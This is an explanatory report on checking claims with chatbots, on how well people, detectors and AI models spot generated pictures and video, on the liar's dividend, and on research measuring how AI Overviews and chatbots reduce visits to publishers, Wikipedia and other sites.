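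Asking a chatbot for evidence, or giving it some, may improve its answer. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when he asks them to look at the evidence and sources again, which he calls a "second whack". Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that 15 models tested on more than 6,000 political claims did better when researchers supplied good evidence. A reader can do something similar by pasting in a relevant official document. Just repeating the question is less useful. In the April 2025 audit, ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok changed their position on a claim only 3% to 4% of the time when researchers asked again, and Gemini 17%.

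Chatbots sometimes cite propaganda, so it helps to open the source. Copilot supported the petition story with an article from AmigoNews.net, which French investigators have traced to employees of Chinese state media. In research by the British think tank Demos, Gemini and other models cited a pro-Russian outlet under EU sanctions (Euronews, 2026). The chatbot's answer may not include a clear warning. Of the 30 answers in the April 2025 audit that cited a Pravda site without endorsing its claim, about a third presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports". Searching for the site's name, as a lateral reader would, can turn up facts about the site that its own pages leave out. Checking the web address also helps because, as DW warns, fake news sites sometimes copy the layout of established ones. In the *Le Point* case, a search of the magazine's own website would have turned up no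 such story.

An independent report helps most when the first verdict is uncertain. In the example where 10% of claims are false, a "false" verdict has a 50% chance of being right. If a second check has the same error rate, makes its mistakes independently of the first and gives the same verdict, the chance rises to 90%. Two chatbots that read the same planted article are not independent, and neither are five websites that copied one press release. A court record or a fact-checker who interviewed witnesses is much better. If nothing like that exists yet, the claim is unconfirmed whatever the chatbot's verdict, and it makes sense to wait a few days before sharing it, since fact-checks often appear only after a rumour has spread.

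## Checking whether a picture or video is real

A photograph or recording used to be good evidence that something had happened, because a convincing fake took skill and time. Anyone can now generate a realistic picture, voice or video from a written description. Older tricks, such as putting a false caption on real footage, still work. Someone checking a picture or video therefore needs to know whether it is real and whether it shows what the caption describes.

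### How well people spot generated material

*As good as chance*, a review that pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found that people judged 55.5% of items correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. They scored 62.1% on audio, 57.3% on video and 53.2% on images, but none of these averages was clearly above chance. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of faces and found a similar score of 56.1%.

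Much of that research used older fakes, so recent tests are a better guide. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), adults judged portraits that ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 made in July 2025. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (*Synthetic Realities*, 2025) showed 87 people silent clips of film scenes, history and nature. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (*DF26*, 2026) used five-second silent clips of one person speaking, from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Liang, Ma and colleagues (*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, 2026) had 20 reviewers judge footage of wars, disasters and other crises.

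| Material | Generated items people recognised | Real items people called generated |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 84.7% | 14.3% |
| Film, history and nature clips | 57% | 36% |
| One person speaking | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| Crisis footage | 60.3% | 22.8% |

Viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues called 52.6% of generated clips fake, compared with about 24% of real ones. The researchers describe the 52.6% as barely above chance, but the viewers did better than that, because viewers who couldn't tell the difference would have called both kinds of clip fake equally often.

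When one generator, the open-source model LTX 2.3, animated the first frame of a real video, viewers called the result fake only 25.2% of the time. In the 2025 test by Sarfraz and colleagues, pictures animated by an earlier LTX model were the easiest fakes to spot, and were spotted 79% of the time. The two tests used different clips, but the contrast suggests that advice about telltale glitches can go out of date quickly.

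Accuracy also varies with the viewer's age and the material. On the portraits, it fell from about 88% among people in their 20s to about 66% among those in their 60s. Pavão (2025) chose difficult pictures for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, and people got only 54% right. Viewers in Sarfraz and colleagues' test called real nature footage AI-generated slightly more than half the time.

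Like a chatbot's "false" verdict, a feeling that a clip looks fake is weak evidence when most clips are real. If 10% of the clips in someone's feed were generated and they misjudged clips at the rates Shykula and colleagues measured, four in five of the clips they took for fakes would be real.

Looking harder for flaws may not help people tell whether a video is real. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 viewers and found that they changed when the viewers judged a clip to be fake, whether or not it was. The researchers suggest that people who suspect a video is fake search it for anomalies that would confirm their suspicion.

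### Earlier copies and independent footage

Looking for information elsewhere usually helps more than examining the picture itself. The first check is a reverse image search with a tool such as Google Lens or TinEye, which converts the picture into a numerical description and looks for similar pictures in its index. For a video, a reader can search with screenshots from a few different moments.

The aim is to find the earliest copy and its original caption. A copy older than the supposed event proves that the picture or video doesn't show that event. For example, a video of a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia can't show a missile attack on Tel Aviv in 2026. But finding no earlier copy proves little. A newly generated picture has none, and an old one may have appeared only in a private group or a place the search engine doesn't cover. The search can also miss a copy if the picture has been cropped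 or mirrored.

The second check is to look for footage of the same event filmed by someone else. If a large fire really broke out in a city centre, several people probably filmed it from different angles. Buildings, weather and shadows should match across the clips, and street-level or satellite pictures can confirm the location. Reposts of one clip don't count as independent footage, even if each has a different caption.

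Matching the location is not enough to show that a video is real. Liang and colleagues gave generators the first frame of a real crisis video and had them produce a made-up continuation. The buildings in such a clip can match the real street even though the events never happened. A second recording of the same moment is much better evidence, but one may not exist if the event happened in a private room or had few witnesses.

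Neither check has a general error rate, because each depends on what other people filmed and where they posted it.

### Origin records and watermarks

Some cameras and editing programs attach an origin record to a file, describing how the file was made and edited. The main standard is C2PA, whose records may appear under the name Content Credentials. Each record also contains a digital signature and a code calculated from the file's contents. If someone changes the contents without updating the record, a checking tool can show that the code no longer matches.

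The record can easily get lost, though. A screenshot doesn't include it, and platforms may strip it when they process an upload. A picture with a valid record can also be misleading, because a camera can sign a photograph of a screen, and anyone can put a false caption on a signed photograph.

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google's Veo 3 video generator adds one called SynthID, which is too faint for people to notice but can be detected by software. Google's Gemini app can check an uploaded picture for this mark. Such a watermark can survive a screenshot, but heavy editing may damage it. A tool for detecting one company's mark won't necessarily find another's, and people who run an open-source generator on their own computer may be able to leave the watermark out. Visible marks are even less dependable. Shykula and colleagues paid for clips from four commercial generators,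 and none of the clips they used had a visible watermark.

Finding a genuine AI watermark is strong evidence that a picture is generated, but finding none is only weak evidence that it's real. How weak depends on the share of generated pictures that have no detectable mark by the time a reader sees them, which varies with the generator and the platform. Suppose half of the pictures someone checks are generated, 40% of those still have a mark, and no real picture has one. Of every 100 pictures, 20 have a mark and 80 don't, and 30 of those 80 are generated. So finding no mark only reduces the chance that a picture is generated from 50% to about 38%.

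### Detectors

A detector is a program trained on real and generated examples to score how likely a new file is to be generated. Researchers often measure its discrimination, which is how well its scores separate generated files from real ones, on a scale where guessing gets 50% and perfect separation gets 100%. Steyvers and colleagues used the same measure for people's confidence in AI answers.

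Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors from recent research, all trained on a collection of face manipulations published in 2019. The detectors scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on an older collection of altered and animated faces, but between 44.0% and 69.7% on the new clips. Retraining the best one on clips from a single newer generator raised its average from 76.0% to 82.3%, but retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered the average to 72.3%. A frequently updated detector might do better, but its makers would have to keep collecting examples from new generators.

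Sharing a generated clip can also make a detector miss it. Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to videos on social media and measured how many generated clips were still caught by five configurations of AI models trained to judge video.

| What the researchers did to the clips | Generated clips caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.0% |
| Re-encoded them | 29.9% |
| Re-encoded them and added a news badge | 14.0% |
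| Re-encoded them and halved their width and height | 7.9% |
| All of these, with a lower frame rate | 1.4% |

The badge halved the share of fakes that the detectors caught, although it didn't change the scene. By the last row, the detectors were labeling almost everything real, so a "real" verdict on a clip from social media may be very weak evidence that the clip is real.

Detectors can also mistake real recordings for fakes. In *Warning*, a 2023 study of generated speech, they were perfect on voices like those in their training data but often labelled unfamiliar real voices as fake. Listeners misjudged about a quarter of the clips, but averaging many listeners' answers worked far better. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) argues that people who examine pictures together on Reddit may also do better than individuals.

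Still, detectors can sometimes identify fakes that people miss. Three of the nine detectors scored between 79% and 84% on the LTX 2.3 clips that viewers couldn't tell from real ones. But the best detector for one generator may do no better than guessing on another, and a reader rarely knows which generator made a clip.

### Asking a chatbot

Some of the models behind chatbots now judge clear portraits better than most people do. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 models four labelled examples, then gave them the portraits from the human test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, judging 92.8% correctly, compared with 85% for people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 recognised every generated portrait but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated. Across six rounds, most of them with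 different labelled examples, the models changed their verdict on about one portrait in four.

Videos are harder to check than pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 34.3% of the AI-generated crisis clips that had fooled all five of Liang and colleagues' reviewers, and 49.9% of a general sample of clips from the same generators.

These tests ask only whether a picture is generated, but people also want to know what it shows. Full Fact began testing this in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models. In August, the charity reported 39 major errors from the first five months, some of them shared by several models. It found 33 before publishing its articles and six afterwards. Of the 33, 27 were about pictures or videos:

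| Error | Cases |
|---|---|
| Accepted a fake or edited picture or video as real | 14 |
| Linked real footage to the wrong event, place or date | 10 |
| Mistook a video game or television drama for real footage | 2 |
| Called real footage AI-generated | 1 |

Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. They corrected themselves after Full Fact published its article. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not correct its claim that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

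Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. The single case of real footage being called AI-generated doesn't show that this mistake is rare, because Full Fact mostly asked about misleading claims.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer interface and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. A chatbot that can't open the picture may be judging only the text around it. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it tried them later. But by then the chatbot could have found Full Fact's corrections, and Full Fact described one of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as part of Google's newest generation.

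Uploading the file avoids the problem with links. As with written claims, the most useful part of the reply is a lead the reader can check, such as an earlier copy or the name of a street.

### Dismissing real footage as fake

If any video could be fake, someone caught on a real one can deny it. Legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of this lie the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that tested the idea with more than 15,000 American adults. People read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw a made-up statement in which the politician called the story or video fake.

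Lying about a written report raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and by 0.21 when it blamed political opponents. In one experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.

A politician's false denial of a real video worked in only one of four tests. In that test, just after the November 2022 elections, the politician blamed opponents. Video was still fairly good protection against such denials, but the experiments predate current generators. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* suggests that these lies could become more effective as more people learn about deepfakes.

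*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer but much smaller experiment that found a benefit with video. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany watched real footage of one of two American politicians slurring their words, then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more likely to think the video was manipulated.

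The two results may not conflict. Schiff and colleagues compared the lie about a video with saying nothing, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which admits the fault and may lower ratings by itself. Greater doubt about the video accounted for only about 0.2 points of the lie's 1.2-point advantage, so most of that advantage may come from not apologising.

In court, falsely claiming that a recording is fake can help a defendant even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that this could happen at the International Criminal Court. For example, a commander shown giving an unlawful order could say that the voice was cloned, and the prosecution might then have to spend time proving that the recording was real.

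### Trust fell and visits rose

Neither the American nor the German experiment found that false claims of fakery reduced trust in the media. Showing people how hard generated pictures are to spot did reduce it, but only slightly. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in early 2025 on 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers. Half saw three pairs of pictures and tried to say which were generated. The others took a quiz about where news pictures came from.

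People who took the AI quiz got 28% of its questions right, barely more than the 25% they would have got by guessing among the four possible answers. Afterwards, they were 0.31 standard deviations more concerned about misinformation than the other group, and their trust in a range of news outlets and social networks was about 0.1 standard deviations lower. Even trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which averaged about 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 3, fell by 0.02 points.

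Yet participants who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more than the comparison group in the first three days, among the roughly 6,000 people Campante and colleagues could follow. The difference was no longer statistically clear after the first five days. But after five months, about 3% of the AI quiz group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the others.

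Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If fakes make every source less reliable but leave a careful newspaper more reliable than its rivals, readers may trust the newspaper slightly less and still need it more. This may not apply to people who already trust no outlet much. A survey of a different group in February 2026 found no difference in concern or trust, but that group's trust in the newspaper averaged almost exactly 3 out of 3, so a change would have been hard to detect.

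### More suspicion or better discernment

People can become more suspicious without getting better at telling real clips from fakes. In the test by Shykula and colleagues, people believed 76.0% of real clips and 47.4% of generated ones. Discernment, the gap between those figures, was 28.6 percentage points, compared with 50 points for older fakes. Newer generators had reduced discernment without making people any less likely to believe real clips. If a warning led people to reject an extra tenth of both real and generated clips, they would catch more fakes but also dismiss more genuine evidence, and their discernment would not improve.

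General warnings seem to have roughly this effect. In two online experiments, telling voters about deepfakes made them disbelieve both real and manipulated videos more often, without making them better at identifying the manipulated ones. The German newspaper's quiz raised concern and lowered trust, but the researchers didn't test whether readers got better at telling real pictures from fake ones.

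People can also reject a fake for reasons that would lead them to reject real footage. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on AI-generated clips about Sudan. Commenters generally distrusted the posts, but mostly because the message clashed with their politics. Only 10.3% of the comments were about the use of AI.

There is better evidence that specific training helps people tell real from fake. In *As good as chance*, average accuracy was 65.1% in experiments that gave people help such as practice with feedback or AI support, compared with 55.5% overall. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve people's judgment of faces. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports a gain among professionals tested on 47 real photographs and 50 generated images. But simply playing people examples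 of generated speech barely helped in the 2023 study of voices, and people who learn to spot one generator's mistakes may not be able to spot the next one's.

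## Measuring whether people still visit the sources

Someone who reads an AI summary may never open the pages it draws on. The owners of those pages then lose a visitor, and perhaps advertising income, a subscriber or a volunteer editor. Many websites have had fewer visitors from Google since AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024, but the summaries may not be the reason. To measure their effect, researchers must estimate how many people would have visited without them, and some methods do this much better than others.

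### Traffic before and after the launch

The easiest method is to compare a website's traffic before and after the launch of AI Overviews. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that visits to Business Insider from unpaid search results fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Overviews existed for only the last 11 months of that period, so much of the fall may have come before the launch. At *The New York Times*, the share of traffic that came from search fell from almost 44% to 36.5% over the same three years, but that share would also fall if more readers came straight to the newspaper's website.

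A comparison over a shorter period leaves less time for other changes to affect traffic. According to Search Engine Journal, the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next found that Google sent its median member 10% fewer visitors in May and June 2025 than a year earlier, based on data from 19 members. Xu and colleagues note that twice as many publishers reported a fall as a rise. But AI Overviews had already launched by mid-May 2024, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of their later spread.

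Searches that show no summary can help to separate the effect of AI Overviews from other changes. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, looked at organic clicks, which are clicks on unpaid results that lead to an outside website. On searches with an AI Overview, the organic click rate fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025, according to PPC Land. On searches without one, it fell by 41% in a year, UCLA Anderson Review reports. If the 41% is what would have happened anyway, the extra fall on searches with a summary is:

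1 − (0.39 ÷ 0.59) ≈ 34%

This estimate is rough because the two figures may cover different months. Seer also found clicks on advertisements fell 68% on searches with a summary. A later experiment found no such effect, which suggests Seer's figures include changes that AI Overviews did not cause.

### Searches with and without a summary

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults to compare 68,879 different Google searches, all made in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI Overview.

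| What people did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The two columns contain different kinds of search, which weakens the comparison. Someone who types "reddit" wants to visit Reddit, and Google has little reason to show a summary. Someone who asks for the date of the next full moon might have found it on the results page even without a summary. Google said that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

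In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later tested whether such differences explained the gap. The gap remained after they accounted for each person's habits, the length of the search, whether it was a question and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. For a short search that wasn't a question, an AI Overview was associated with roughly half the odds of a click, which would reduce a 15% chance to about 8%. But two people can type the same words for different purposes, and the researchers say their data can't establish cause.

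Pew also had to reconstruct what people had seen by running their searches again in April, several weeks later. Some summaries would have appeared or disappeared by then, putting some searches in the wrong group. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike, so the true gap may have been larger.

### English Wikipedia against other languages

Another method is to compare people affected by a change with people it did not reach. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States months before it introduced them elsewhere, and Wikipedia publishes traffic figures for the same article in many languages. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) therefore compared changes in traffic to English articles with changes in traffic to the same articles in other languages. A larger fall in English could be due to AI Overviews. Economists call this a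 difference-in-differences design.

The first version, from February 2026, compared English articles with their Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese versions and put the loss at about 15%. Many people still quote that figure, but it depended on subtracting page views instead of comparing percentages. The averages in the paper show why this matters:

| Average daily views per article | Before | After | Change in views | Change in percent |
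|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458.4 | 1,216.2 | −242.3 | −16.6% |
| The other four languages combined | 153.4 | 132.7 | −20.8 | −13.5% |

Subtracting 20.8 from 242.3 leaves about 221 lost views per English article, or 15%. But articles in the other languages had far fewer views to begin with and lost almost as large a share of them. In percentage terms, English articles lost less than 4% more than the others.

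Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan revised the study in October 2026. They now compare percentages, count only visits from search engines, and use German and French as the comparison languages, with about half a million articles in each comparison. English search traffic fell by 5.5% relative to German and 4.8% relative to French, which they estimate is about 100 million fewer visits a month.

The result still depends on the comparison language. The fall is 16.5% when Japanese is the comparison, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give this less weight because the Japanese edition has a different readership and they could follow it for only a few months. The German and French results hold only if English traffic would have drifted away from the other language after the launch by no more than 35% to 40% of the largest drift seen before it. A bigger drift, perhaps because English speakers took up chatbots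 faster, could account for the whole fall.

But the 5% is an average over all of English Wikipedia's search traffic, which includes many readers who live outside the United States or whose searches showed no summary. The effect on readers who did see a summary must be larger.

### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided most of these problems by choosing at random who saw AI Overviews. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. It also checked their recent history to screen out people who used the computer mainly for paid surveys. PPC Land reports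 that 3,710 people started the screening and 1,065 took part.

The extension assigned each person at random to one of three groups:

- 396 people used Google as usual.
- 374 people had their AI Overviews hidden. The extension removed each summary as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure. For the second group, the extension also recorded when Google would have shown a summary, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search in both groups. A zero-click search here is one where the person clicks no organic result.

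| | Google as usual | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search, AI Overview triggered | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches, AI Overview triggered | 72% | 54% |
| Ad clicks per search, AI Overview triggered | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Organic clicks per search, no AI Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches, no AI Overview | 50% | 47% |

AI Overviews therefore cut organic clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared (1 − 0.38 ÷ 0.61). Equivalently, hiding them raised clicks by about 60%. On searches without an AI Overview, the small differences between the groups could be due to chance, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

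A June 2026 revision put the fall at 39.8%, with 0.37 clicks per search instead of 0.62, according to PPC Land. Agarwal and Sen also switched the groups after the first two weeks. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that people who lost their summaries began clicking more and people who regained them began clicking less.

The whole effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. In those searches, people clicked an average of 0.32 times with the summary and 0.60 times without it. Summaries lower down made no difference, but Google decides where to put them, so those searches may have differed in other ways. The first ordinary result lost the most visits. The effect was stronger for people over 37 and for those comfortable with AI tools.

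The experiment also provides a check on Pew's method. In the group that used Google as usual, searches with a summary led to 40% fewer organic clicks than searches without one, close to the true effect of 38%. In the group with summaries hidden, searches that would have shown a summary led to almost the same number of clicks as those that wouldn't have. So Pew's comparison was probably less misleading than Google suggested, at least about the relative size of the gap.

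Results from the AI Mode group are much weaker evidence. Many of its members uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so those who stayed probably disliked AI Mode less than those who left. Even so, they made only 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual, and counting a whole conversation as one search raises the AI Mode figure. The group rated its satisfaction about 2.9 out of 5, against 4.0 in the other groups, though people who choose AI Mode might like it better than people who have to use it for every search.

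Agarwal and Sen published their plan in advance in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. They had hoped for about 1,500 participants, but their pilots suggested that 125 per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks. The experiment left out phones, which is a more important limit. Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may show none of a summary's sources until the user taps "Show more", so the effect on phones could be quite different.

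### Google's reply that the lost visits had little value

Google disputes that the loss of visits is serious. Liz Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that total organic clicks were "relatively stable" from year to year and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits from which people don't quickly return to the results. Google has published no figures to support either claim. Reid has since described the lost visits as "bounce clicks".

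In their revised paper, Agarwal and Sen test whether AI summaries mainly removed worthless visits. If so, worthless visits should have made up a larger share of visits by people who saw no summaries. But in both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds. Time spent on the sites didn't differ detectably either.

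These results are far from Google's account. Per 100 affected searches, people made 62 organic clicks without summaries and 37 with them. If the 25 extra visits had all ended within ten seconds, along with 18% of the other 37, about half of all visits in the group without summaries would have been that short. The actual share was 18%.

The summaries did not make people happier with Google. In a survey at the end of the experiment, both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. The survey may have missed some benefits of the summaries. Agarwal acknowledged in an interview with Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that people may forget small conveniences by the end of two weeks. The survey also didn't measure whether people found correct answers or how much time they saved.

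### From affected searches to all searches

The 38% applies only to searches that show an AI Overview. To estimate the loss over all searches, multiply it by the share of searches that show one, which was 42% in the experiment and 67% in the question-heavy collection that Aral and colleagues used:

42% × 38% ≈ 16%

67% × 38% ≈ 25%

This shortcut assumes that searches with and without a summary would otherwise lead to the same number of clicks, which was nearly true in the experiment. Total clicks per person support the lower figure. Over two weeks, people with summaries made about 51 organic clicks each, and people without them made about 60, so the summaries reduced the total by about 15%.

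The 25% is less certain because it assumes that AI Overviews would have the same effect on every new kind of search they reach. In the revised study, they appeared on 53% of searches for information but only 15% of those for a particular website and 6% of those aimed at a purchase or similar task. Agarwal and Sen found a clear effect only on searches for information. If Google added AI Overviews mainly to the other kinds of search, the total loss might grow more slowly than calculated.

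Changes in which searches trigger AI summaries may already have affected some industry figures. AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* cites data from the marketing company Semrush showing that the zero-click rate for search terms with AI Overviews fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. People may have started clicking more as they got used to the summaries. But UCLA Anderson Review reports that Semrush also found an increase in searches for a particular website, from under 1% to about 10% of searches that triggered a summary. People making such searches usually click, so the increase could also have lowered the zero-click rate.

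The estimate for Wikipedia is compatible with the experiment. If about one in seven of the searches that used to bring readers to English Wikipedia now showed a summary, a 38% fall in traffic from those searches would reduce its total search traffic by about 5%.

Reid's claim that total clicks are stable could also be true. If clicks per search fell by 16%, about 19% more searches would keep the total the same (1 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.19), and the number of Google searches has been growing. But if those extra searches would have happened anyway, websites still get fewer visits than they would have without AI Overviews.

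Agarwal and Sen found no sign that summaries make people search more, but their estimate is imprecise. It is consistent with summaries increasing searches by about 22 per person over two weeks, from a baseline of roughly 76, or reducing them by about 12.

### Publishers' traffic and income

Publishers have lost more visits than the experiment can explain. AllMind AI's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* summarises figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits from Google Search to publishers fell by 34% between 2024 and 2025. Small publishers lost 60% and large ones 22%. A 16% loss from AI Overviews would account for less than half of the overall fall. Their share is probably even smaller, because the summaries were already running for more than half of 2024 and are less common on news searches. The rest could come from chatbots, social media, changes in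 Google's ranking or a decline that began earlier.

Chatbots started to reduce searching before AI Overviews existed. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Padilla and colleagues that followed 2,041 Americans who took up ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google's Bard in the first year. Their searching didn't change for about five months, then fell by 21.7%. Traffic to the 500 largest websites held up, but traffic to the smallest sites, which together made up a quarter of all browsing, fell by 41.8%. Requests to the companies that supply display advertising to websites also dropped, while people saw as many search advertisements as before.

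Some of the earlier decline in visits to sources is unrelated to chatbots. The publisher Dotdash Meredith got about 60% of its traffic from Google in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and the share has since fallen to about a third. Google was already answering some questions on its results page before that release.

Digiday reports that British magazine publishers told the country's competition regulator that many of their brands had lost 10% to 25% of their click rate in a year, even where their search position was stable. A drop in the rankings therefore can't explain those losses. But the publishers want the regulator to act against Google, so they have a reason to submit their worst cases.

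Evidence of the financial effects comes mostly from what companies say about themselves. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after losing search traffic, and Vox Media blamed the "decimation of search traffic" when it began selling parts of its business in May 2026. At least three businesses that Google had invited to a meeting for website creators in October 2024 have since closed. Other pressures could have contributed to these cuts, sales and closures.

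None of the controlled studies measured revenue. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that the visits Wikipedia lost would have been worth between $0.9 million and $3.1 million a month to a site with advertising. A publisher's loss depends on how much it relies on search. A site that gets 36.5% of its visits from search, as *The New York Times* did, would lose about 6% of its total visits if search traffic fell by 16%. A travel blog that gets nearly all its readers from Google would lose almost the full 16%, or more if most of its articles answer simple questions.

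### Whether chatbot visits or licences make up the loss

Links in AI summaries bring few visitors back to the sources. In Agarwal and Sen's data, they produced about 8% of clicks. Pew's figure of 1% looks much lower only because it is a share of page visits rather than clicks. Users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, so the summary links received about one click in nine.

Chatbots send even fewer visitors to other websites. In the American desktop records that Shi and colleagues studied, people visited an outside website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. One ChatGPT session can contain many questions, so the gap per question is wider. Between October 2024 and July 2025, about three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it to another site.

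The totals in those records are even further apart. Google sent about 31.5 million visits to outside websites and ChatGPT sent 168,000, or one for every 187 from Google. If AI Overviews had reduced Google's total by only 5%, the lost visits would have been about ten times the number ChatGPT sent. ChatGPT's referrals have since grown. AdExchanger reports that ChatGPT sent publishers 1.2 billion visits between September and November 2025, 52% more than a year earlier, but Chartbeat still attributed under 1% of publishers' page views to all chatbots combined.

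A larger share of visits from ChatGPT than from Google goes to reference works, academic publishers and software tools. The share going to websites funded by advertising, which have the most to lose from falling traffic, is 27.5 percentage points smaller.

AI companies can also pay publishers for the right to use their work. Sen told Seufert that about 20 major international outlets had signed licensing deals with Google. Such payments may replace some lost advertising income, but Agarwal and Sen point out that a visit can also bring a publisher a subscriber, a regular reader or information about what its audience wants. Small publishers have little bargaining power and may get no deal. Without published figures for both the payments and the lost income, we cannot tell whether any publisher with a deal gains more than it loses.

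### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia doesn't sell advertising, but it needs readers because some become editors or donors. The first studies after ChatGPT's release found no widespread loss of readers. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found that visitor numbers rose in several languages, including English, where they rose by 8.0%. But the increases were generally larger in languages spoken where ChatGPT was unavailable, so ChatGPT may have slowed growth in the others.

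Averages can hide losses on particular subjects. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) compared articles that closely resembled ChatGPT's writing on the same subject with articles that did not. They concluded that people engage less with Wikipedia where AI offers similar content.

In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that page views by people had fallen by about 8% in a year. It blamed both generative AI and social media. This is another before-and-after figure, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to each.

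Any harm to the Wikipedia articles themselves would take longer to appear. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that people contribute more when they have a bigger audience, so fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors and staler articles. AI answers that draw on those articles would then get worse too. The researchers did not test whether this decline has begun.

### Stack Overflow and Reddit

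The clearest loss of volunteer work is on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The number of new questions fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, cited in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026). A chatbot can often fix code directly, and the programmer can run the corrected code to see whether it works. AI Overviews can't have caused this fall, because it happened more than a year before they launched.

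Reddit, where people also discuss opinions and experiences, did not suffer a comparable decline after ChatGPT appeared. Zhang and colleagues found that AI Overviews increased activity there. They used Reddit's adult communities as a comparison group because Google includes these communities in ordinary results but doesn't cite them in AI Overviews. Google extended the summaries to six more countries in August 2024. Across 105,012 communities, daily comments then rose by 12.0% in those that AI Overviews could cite, relative to the adult ones.

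The gain was more than twice as large in communities built around personal experience as in those that mainly share facts. Someone who asks what it's like to live in Paris may see a summary of a Reddit discussion and want to read the whole thing, whereas someone who asks for the capital of France has no reason to read further.

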